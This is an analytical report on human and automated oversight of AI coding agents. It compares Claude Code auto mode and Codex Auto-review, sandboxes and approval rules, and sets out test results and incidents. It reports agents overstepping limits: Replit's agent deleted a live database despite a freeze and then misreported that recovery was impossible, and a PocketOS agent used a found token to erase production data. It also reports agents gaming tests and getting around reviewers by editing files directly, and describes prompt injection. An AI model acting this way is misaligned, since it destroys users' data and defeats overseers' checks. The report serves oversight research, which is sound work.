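Plans also concern what the user wants, which the user knows well. The employee in the billing job may be unable to judge a long database command, but knows which customers should get a refund. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers put a lot of effort into drafting plans with the agent and questioning them, partly to avoid repairs later, and rarely watched the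 agent while it ran.

This fits the reasons developers give for interrupting an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Developers also review code and actions differently. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that a code change gives reviewers something concrete to inspect and return to, whereas an action prompt requires them to predict, often in the middle of other work, effects that may never appear in the code.

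People who work carefully on a plan may check the result less carefully. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed the result because they assumed the agent had followed it. If the agent departed from a good plan halfway through, that assumption would lead them to miss the problem.

Reviewers can become less attentive over time even when they have concrete code to inspect. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and this drop tended to be largest among the people whose approvals rose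 most.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, noting that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise. But they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents probably improved during those months, which would have given reviewers good reason to approve more and comment less. Even the later approval rate is far below 97%, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because reviewers of a pull request can also comment without deciding.

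### When nobody sees the prompt, or the prompt shows too little

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any. The researchers attributed each report to one or more causes in the model, the harness or the user's review.

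Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do (six had both problems). So in at least 74 of the 105, the main problem with review was that the user wasn't checking actions before they ran. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data.

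Public reports like these can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people rarely post about the deletions they refused, only the ones that went through. The collection does show that the failures include two quite different problems, and more attention would solve only one of them.

A prompt for the command "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code setup.py contains to run. A developer could read that prompt carefully and learn almost nothing about what approval would do. Some experiments change what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), one such experiment, collected 960 approval decisions from 80 volunteers.

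Even people who make an effort can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

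## What checks the agent's actions when no person is asked?

Developers can still limit an agent that no longer asks for permission. Sandboxes restrict what the agent can reach, fixed rules allow or refuse particular commands, and an automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, judges the remaining actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the combined effect with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which ran without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so the work stopped for a person only three times.

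### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* divides it into file isolation, which lets commands change files only in chosen folders, and network isolation, which lets them connect only to approved servers. Each is weak without the other, because an agent with open network access can send out any password file it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

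The limits also cover every program that a command starts, so a sandboxed script such as setup.py can't write outside the permitted folders, whatever code it contains. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, which would reduce the 60 prompts in the 40-minute job to about ten.

Codex relies even more heavily on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the usual setting for local work lets the agent read files, edit inside the project folder and run routine commands without asking. The agent stops to ask for approval before going further, for example to use the network.

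A sandbox doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones inside its boundary. The agent can still ruin the project it is working on, and if it has any network access, it can leak whatever it can read. Some tools may also run outside the sandbox, including tools plugged in from outside in both Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in file tools also run directly on the user's computer. To confine everything, users have to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

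The bigger difficulty is that much useful work happens outside the sandbox. In the billing job, the refunds and emails have no effect unless they leave it. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code handles one such case, uploading code, by keeping the user's GitHub credentials out of the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload, a separate program checks that the code is going to the permitted branch, and only then adds the credentials. This works well for an action that somebody can define in advance, but each new kind of action needs its own set-up.

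### Fixed rules

A fixed rule allows a command, refuses it or requires a person's approval, depending on the pattern the command matches. OpenAI (2026) describes the rules it applies to its own staff's agents. The agents may list and view pull requests without approval, and may inspect running services but not change them. The network rules allow expected addresses, block the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and require approval for unfamiliar addresses. Administrators set some of these limits centrally, and users can't override them.

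A rule has the advantage of producing the same result every time. A user can also tell Claude Code "don't push" in conversation, and auto mode's reviewer will block matching actions. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses older messages in a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

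Rules match a command's wording, though, and the same wording can have very different effects. Allowing the exact command that runs a project's tests is fairly safe, but many people write much broader rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

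A rule also can't determine whether the user wanted a particular branch deleted. Blocking all deletions would stop the agent from cleaning up when asked. Automated reviewers exist for these cases.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and released it to all users in July. It became the default on individual and team plans in August and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

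- **Actions that change nothing**, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most powerful commands skip review.
- **Edits to files inside the project folder** also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The current version makes an exception for certain protected files.
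- **Everything else** goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer is a separate AI model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict and is told to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slow and expensive reasoning.

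Anthropic gives the reviewer a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block by default, such as mass deletion in cloud storage, disabling logs, and sending data to a service the user never named. The reviewer then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. On paper, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches from the shared server, the reviewer should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The user can get past these only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

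The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool output because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted there (prompt injection). Before the agent reads tool output, a separate program scans it for such instructions and attaches a warning if it finds any.

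Anthropic tried alternatives. When it included the explanations and outputs, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. The reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions when shown only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested. The chosen design still leaves out information the reviewer sometimes needs. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whose job that is. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

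When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user starts getting permission prompts again. Users can't change these thresholds.

During an overnight run, there may be nobody to prompt. In March, the software ended such a run when it reached the limit, but by September it refused the action and let the agent continue. Each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once 43% of the time with three attempts and 84% of the time with ten. Repeated attempts at the same thing are not independent, so the real risk probably rises more slowly, but a limit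 on attempts is still worth having for unattended runs.

### Auto-review in Codex

In OpenAI's equivalent, released in April 2026, a second Codex agent decides in the user's place when Codex asks to do something the sandbox forbids. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who answers the request, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
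|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Reading, most edits in the project folder, commands under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and rules already allow |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, tool calls, a few facts about the repository | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their output |
| Can the reviewer look things up? | No, though the software checks some facts for it | Yes, with read-only checks, which it rarely makes |
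| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | The user gets prompts again | The current turn stops |

The two companies made opposite choices about whether to show tool output to the reviewer. Codex's reviewer sees it, so it can find out from earlier output who owns job abc123, but it may also read text that an attacker has planted there. Neither reviewer sees the agent's hidden reasoning.

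A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy forbids users to approve that kind of action.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. The other 0.9% is roughly a false-alarm rate if the users were right to approve. But people sometimes approve requests they should refuse, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

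Real traffic at OpenAI contains few dangerous actions, so the researchers built artificial ones to measure how often the reviewer missed them. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases in which the agent overreached. It caught 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases in the main categories, or 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. They report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions or does its damage inside the sandbox.

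### What Anthropic's tests show

In March, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. The second stage therefore removes most false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage correctly blocked. In a further test on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, the miss rate was 5.7%.

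The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly recognised the danger but read too much into the user's words. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

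Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions over two weeks. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more context. When Apollo tested it again, the share of all attacks that the reviewer missed had fallen from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. On the attacks Apollo had held back, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. If the miss rate on the held-back attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to attacks Anthropic had not seen. But the 7% does not replace the 17%, because Apollo's deliberate attacks differ from an overeager agent's mistakes.

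Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

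This comparison comes closest to measuring harm in ordinary use, but the sessions were far from a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because people give auto mode bigger jobs. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged or how often human graders agreed with the model. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

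At Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure could therefore come from a useful reviewer or from one that blocks only harmless actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the models. Without any reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped over two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked,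 while auto mode had almost none to stop. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Outside researchers have since reported successful attacks on auto mode. Willison, who had asked for independent confirmation of the results, would rather limit what agents can access.

### A test made of vague requests

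Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in April and reported a much less favorable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. The requests varied in how precisely they identified the target, from a single named job to "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets. Each simulated system also contained similar items that the agent should leave alone, such as another user's job with nearly the same name.

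The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an off-limits item. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, or 20%. The agent safely completed 32.8% of requests with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Part of the problem was that many of the actions never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored files, it often opened the list of those files in the project folder and removed entries by hand. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary edit in the second tier, and such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Version control can restore the list, but that may not help if another program has already acted on it. These edits may be unusually common in a simulated system that keeps its records in the project folder, but the reviewer also missed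 64 of the 91 harmful actions that did reach it (70%).

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected actions from everyday work that someone thought went too far, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, where they are hard to tell apart. A reviewer that reliably stops an agent from wiping a production database may still let it delete a colleague's old branch.

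In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests through newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Stronger reviewing models didn't fix this. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to, but it refused every request for a reasoned second-stage verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

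Yang and colleagues then asked what the reviewers would have needed to know. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool output. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the answer key permitted only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Adding one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, changed the results a great deal:

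| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the first run because Yang and colleagues had the reviewers judge the same actions again.)

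The agents benefited even more than the reviewers. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Users may therefore prevent more forbidden actions by writing "only my own files, only in the test environment" than by relying on a better reviewer. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would forget some limits, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete lists.

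The missing rules also don't fully excuse auto mode's mistakes. Its reviewer is supposed to treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden, and Anthropic's example of an action it should block is deleting branches after a vague request to clean them up. In the April test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 forbidden branch deletions. If a request is too vague for the reviewer to judge, it would be safer to block the action and have the agent ask the user.

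Stating the limits isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell what the agent is acting on. Yang and colleagues tested this on several models using a common reviewing procedure. When the models were given the limits but not the tool output, they missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations. When they could also see the output, they missed 4%. Anthropic's decision to hide tool output may be right for prompt injection, but it makes violations like these harder to catch. Codex's reviewer sees the output, but it sometimes approved actions it had judged the user hadn't authorised, because the damage looked limited.

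### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer checks every one. If auto mode is the reviewer, and it misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, it lets through 1.7 harmful actions and blocks 40 harmless ones on average. A person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the paid testers did, lets through 8.6 on average.

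| Source of the rates | Harmful actions let through, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's March tests | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto mode's first stage alone, same tests | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, commands planted among the testers' prompts | 1.1 | Not reported |
| People, same planted commands | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, vague requests in April | 8.1 | 1,980 |

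These rates come from different sets of actions, so most of the rows can't be compared. The person's 8.6 is for clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode's 1.7 is for real overreach that was often harder to recognise. The 8.6 and 1.1 can be compared fairly because both reviewers judged the same commands. Nobody has measured how people would do on the vague requests. More than half of the actions in that test were harmful, so its rates are a poor guide to a workload where only one action in a thousand is harmful.

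The two rows from March do share a test set, and they show that adding the second stage lets through about one more harmful action but raises roughly 800 fewer false alarms. That trade is easy to accept for an agent that edits a website, but if the agent can move customers' money, it might be worth tolerating the extra false alarms to catch the additional harmful action.

With both stages, auto mode blocks about 48 actions, only eight of them correctly. In a single session, that would be enough to reach the limit of twenty twice. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find that one in six was harmful, compared with one in a thousand among all actions. At 20 seconds each, this review would take 16 minutes instead of 55 hours, but it would miss the one or two harmful actions that auto mode had allowed.

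## What happened when organisations removed human review or put it back?

When organisations replace permission prompts with an automated reviewer, a person usually still reviews the finished work. A few organisations have dropped that step too, while others have added human approval after something went wrong.

Cases like these show that a failure is possible and which remedy an organisation chose, but not how often the failure happens, because companies write about projects they are proud of and the public mostly hears about failures that customers noticed. Sometimes the cause is also in doubt. In October 2026, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead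 blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true if a person gave an agent access it shouldn't have had.

### Optional review at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Given a single prompt, Codex can reproduce a reported bug, fix it, test the fix by operating the app, open a pull request and merge it. It is supposed to involve a person only when a decision needs human judgment.

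People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, sends them to other agents for review, and revises them until all the agents approve. Automated checks also reject code that breaks the team's structural rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which others.

In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and ended up with about a million lines of code. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but the team had no comparison project.

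As output grew, people couldn't test the product fast enough, so the team let Codex run its own copies of the app and read their logs. Codex also kept copying weak patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these fixes in under a minute. This is efficient if the fixes are small, but approving a steady stream of them is much like answering permission prompts.

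Using several agent reviewers may also add less protection than one would expect. Three reviewers that each miss 20% of faults would all miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time if their misses were independent, but close to 20% of the time if they were copies of one model with the same blind spots. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults got through, only that the product sometimes breaks and gets fixed.

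Lopopolo argues for merging quickly because, at this volume, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". High output does mean that waiting delays more work, but how easily a mistake can be corrected depends on what the software does. An internal product can be broken for an afternoon without much harm, whereas a wrong rule in the billing job could send out refunds that nobody can recover. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach would work elsewhere without similar investment, and doesn't know how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

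### StrongDM's ban on code review

StrongDM sells software that controls access to servers and databases. One rule of its AI team is "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Agents start from a written specification, write the code, run it and keep revising it without anyone stepping in.

Automated tests were the obvious substitute for review, but the agents took shortcuts to pass them. One was to write code that returned "true" whatever the input, because the test required that answer. In the billing job, the equivalent would be a program that marks every charge as a duplicate and passes because the test contains only duplicates. An agent could also rewrite the test to match faulty code.

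The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code that the agents work on. A model judges the results, and the team calculates

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

The team also built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. With the imitations, it can test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

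Willison (2026) saw a demonstration before the company described the method publicly, so there is some outside confirmation that the team works this way. How well it works is harder to judge, because McCarthy gives no satisfaction score or defect rate. Even a high score could hide serious failures. If 99% of runs satisfy the user, the remaining 1% might be slow pages, or might include giving a stranger access to a database.

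The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, or about $250,000 over a working year. That pays for writing the code as well as checking it, but it is still a large expense to weigh against the time saved on review.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rule against human code review upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulation isn't ready for it. If StrongDM's software let an intruder in, nobody would have checked the faulty code. But somebody would have chosen the specification, the scenarios and the passing score. It probably makes more sense to hold people responsible for those choices than for code that nobody read.

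### Overnight runs at Nuro

Nuro removed the prompts for overnight work but kept the pull request in the morning. According to Vorwerck, Nuro's agents can study errors the company's driving software makes in evaluations, draft a proposal, run experiments and use the results to continue working. Engineers use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, and auto mode checks the others.

The run that produced three pull requests by 5 a.m. is the best-known result, but Vorwerck doesn't say whether Nuro merged any of them. The approach suits work with a measurable target, since the agent can tell whether each attempt helped. Another team at Nuro uses it to reduce the memory a program needs. Given StrongDM's trouble with tests, the morning reviewer has good reason to check more than the target, because an agent could save memory by removing a feature that the measurement doesn't cover.

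### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's agent was able to change a live database during development work for Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce a true freeze, so the checkpoint was only a written instruction that the model could fail to follow.

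The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better recovery tools, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separate development database is the default. None of these changes requires a person to approve each database command. Separating the databases makes such approval unnecessary for most development work, as long as the agent can't reach the live data.

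Nobody disputes the deletion, which Masad called unacceptable, but the reason for it is less clear. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated this. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had also been wrong about whether the data could be restored. NDTV reported that Masad promised a formal investigation.

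*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how separation failed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which runs a platform for car rental companies. A Cursor agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched an unrelated file, found an access token, which works like a password for software, and used it to delete a storage volume. This erased the production database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still trying to restore service.

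This is Crane's account, and other parties might describe it differently. But it suggests that any organisation relying on separate environments can test that separation by searching everything the agent can read for credentials that work on the live system.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon disputes much of the press coverage of two sets of outages, the earlier of which involved Kiro, its coding agent. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions (via Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*). They also said that the engineer involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but an Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that this engineer was using a role with broader permissions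 than expected.

According to Quinn (2026) in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system in December 2025. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in mainland China. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, among other safeguards.

Amazon blames user error and says that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or through manual action. That may well be true, and it is compatible with the employees' account. A person set the permissions too broadly, an agent acted on them, and no second person had to approve the action. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't define "peer" or say whether the new rule covers production access for agents.

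It is also hard to tell whether peer review worked. If such outages happened at random about once a year, there would be a 61% chance of six months without one even if peer review made no difference.

The later outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. By Amazon's account, only one incident involved an AI tool, and the tool had only given advice. It drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer acted on that conclusion. The engineer was already a human check between the AI and the live system, but relied on the AI for the facts. A second approver who trusted the same wiki page might have agreed.

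Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a press report on internal Amazon documents, which traced some failures to missing or bypassed two-person authorisation. Amazon responded by adding what Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, called "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that this applied to roughly 335 critical systems.

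The main dispute is over who now needs approval. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says there is no such requirement. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one no longer included a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes".

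Amazon's denial and the reported reset could both be accurate if the extra approval depends on which system a change affects rather than on whether AI wrote it. That would also be a better rule, because a bad change to the payment system does the same damage whether an agent or a person wrote it, and reviewers may not be able to tell how much of a change came from AI.

Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, objects that Amazon has been laying off the people it needs for peer review. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Roytburg notes that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so it's unclear how many potential reviewers left. Even so, an organisation that adds an approval step without setting aside time for it can expect delays or hurried approvals.

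### Where the checking goes

When a team stops approving individual commands, the next human review is often at the pull request. Suppose reviewers have 20 hours a week for 20 pull requests. If output rises by 25%, as Anthropic reports for auto mode users, the reviewers can spend 48 minutes on each pull request instead of an hour. If they keep spending an hour on each, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches three weeks' work after 12 weeks.

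Engineers on OpenAI's team averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day. The team's 1,500 pull requests added up to a million lines of code, or about 670 lines each, so each engineer's agents produced over 2,300 lines a day. Someone who reads 500 lines an hour would need more than four and a half hours to read them. Review would take even longer, since some pull requests rewrite earlier code and add nothing to the total. Lopopolo doesn't say how many of the 1,500 a person reviewed, only that agents now do almost all of the reviewing.

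Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls review the next bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining the code, and much of that work comes after review. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey and has an interest in that result, but it is consistent with the OpenAI team's lost Fridays. When people skip work during review, they can end up having to repair the code later, when it may already be live.

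*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. This figure doesn't show how often AI code causes outages, because an organisation is counted after just one. If one change in a thousand caused an outage, a team that merged 1,500 changes, as a team at OpenAI did in five months, would have a 78% chance of at least one. The figure also can't show that AI code is worse than code written by people, which has caused outages at many organisations too.

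Careful review also takes uninterrupted time, which may be getting scarcer. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that makes workplace monitoring software. After people adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and time for focused work fell by 9%. The analysis covers far more than software teams, and people who adopt AI may have been getting busier anyway. Still, it gives reason to doubt that time saved on prompts will automatically go into better review.

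A team that reviews every pull request still sees only part of what its agents do. Replit's agent and the one at PocketOS made their deletions directly on live systems, not through proposed code changes, so pull request review could not have stopped either deletion.

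## Where in a workflow can a human checkpoint go?

A reviewer can catch only mistakes that are already visible and prevent only effects that haven't happened yet. Early in a job, almost everything is still preventable, but there is little to inspect. The reviewer has more to inspect as the work proceeds, but by the end some of the damage may be done. Most workflows therefore need more than one checkpoint.

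There are nine main positions. The last two can come up at any time, and a job reaches the others in this order:

| Checkpoint | What triggers it | Useful against | Little use against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Someone sets up the job | Access the job doesn't need | Misuse of access it does need | A few minutes, and no delay later |
| Plan approval | The agent has a plan and has changed nothing | A misunderstood request | Later bugs and departures from the plan | A few minutes, usually while the user is still there |
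| Delegation | The agent is about to hand work to another agent | Permissions and data spreading too far | A mistaken plan that the other agent inherits | High if a person approves every handover |
| Irreversible action | A tool call of a listed kind | Wrong target, amount or moment | Harmless-looking actions that do damage together | The agent waits, perhaps overnight |
| Leaving the private workspace | Publishing, deploying, paying or messaging | Leaks, wrong recipients, faulty results | Damage inside the company | Time to read what is going out |
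| Review of finished work | The agent reports that it is done | Bugs and missing pieces | Anything that has already taken effect | Grows with the amount of work |
| Sampling afterwards | A schedule or a random draw | Errors that recur | Rare errors, and harm already done | Low, with no delay |
| The agent asks for help | The agent lacks something it needs | Vague requests, missing facts | Mistakes the agent is confident about | A wait if nobody is around |
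| An alarm | A limit or a monitor | Runaway spending, odd behaviour | Whatever happened before the alarm | Depends on the number of false alarms |

### Scope, before the agent starts

Whoever sets up a job decides what tools, files, credentials and money the agent can use. GitLab, a platform where teams store, test and release software, is testing a feature that lets a project's owners set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny. According to GitLab, the agent cannot see a denied tool.

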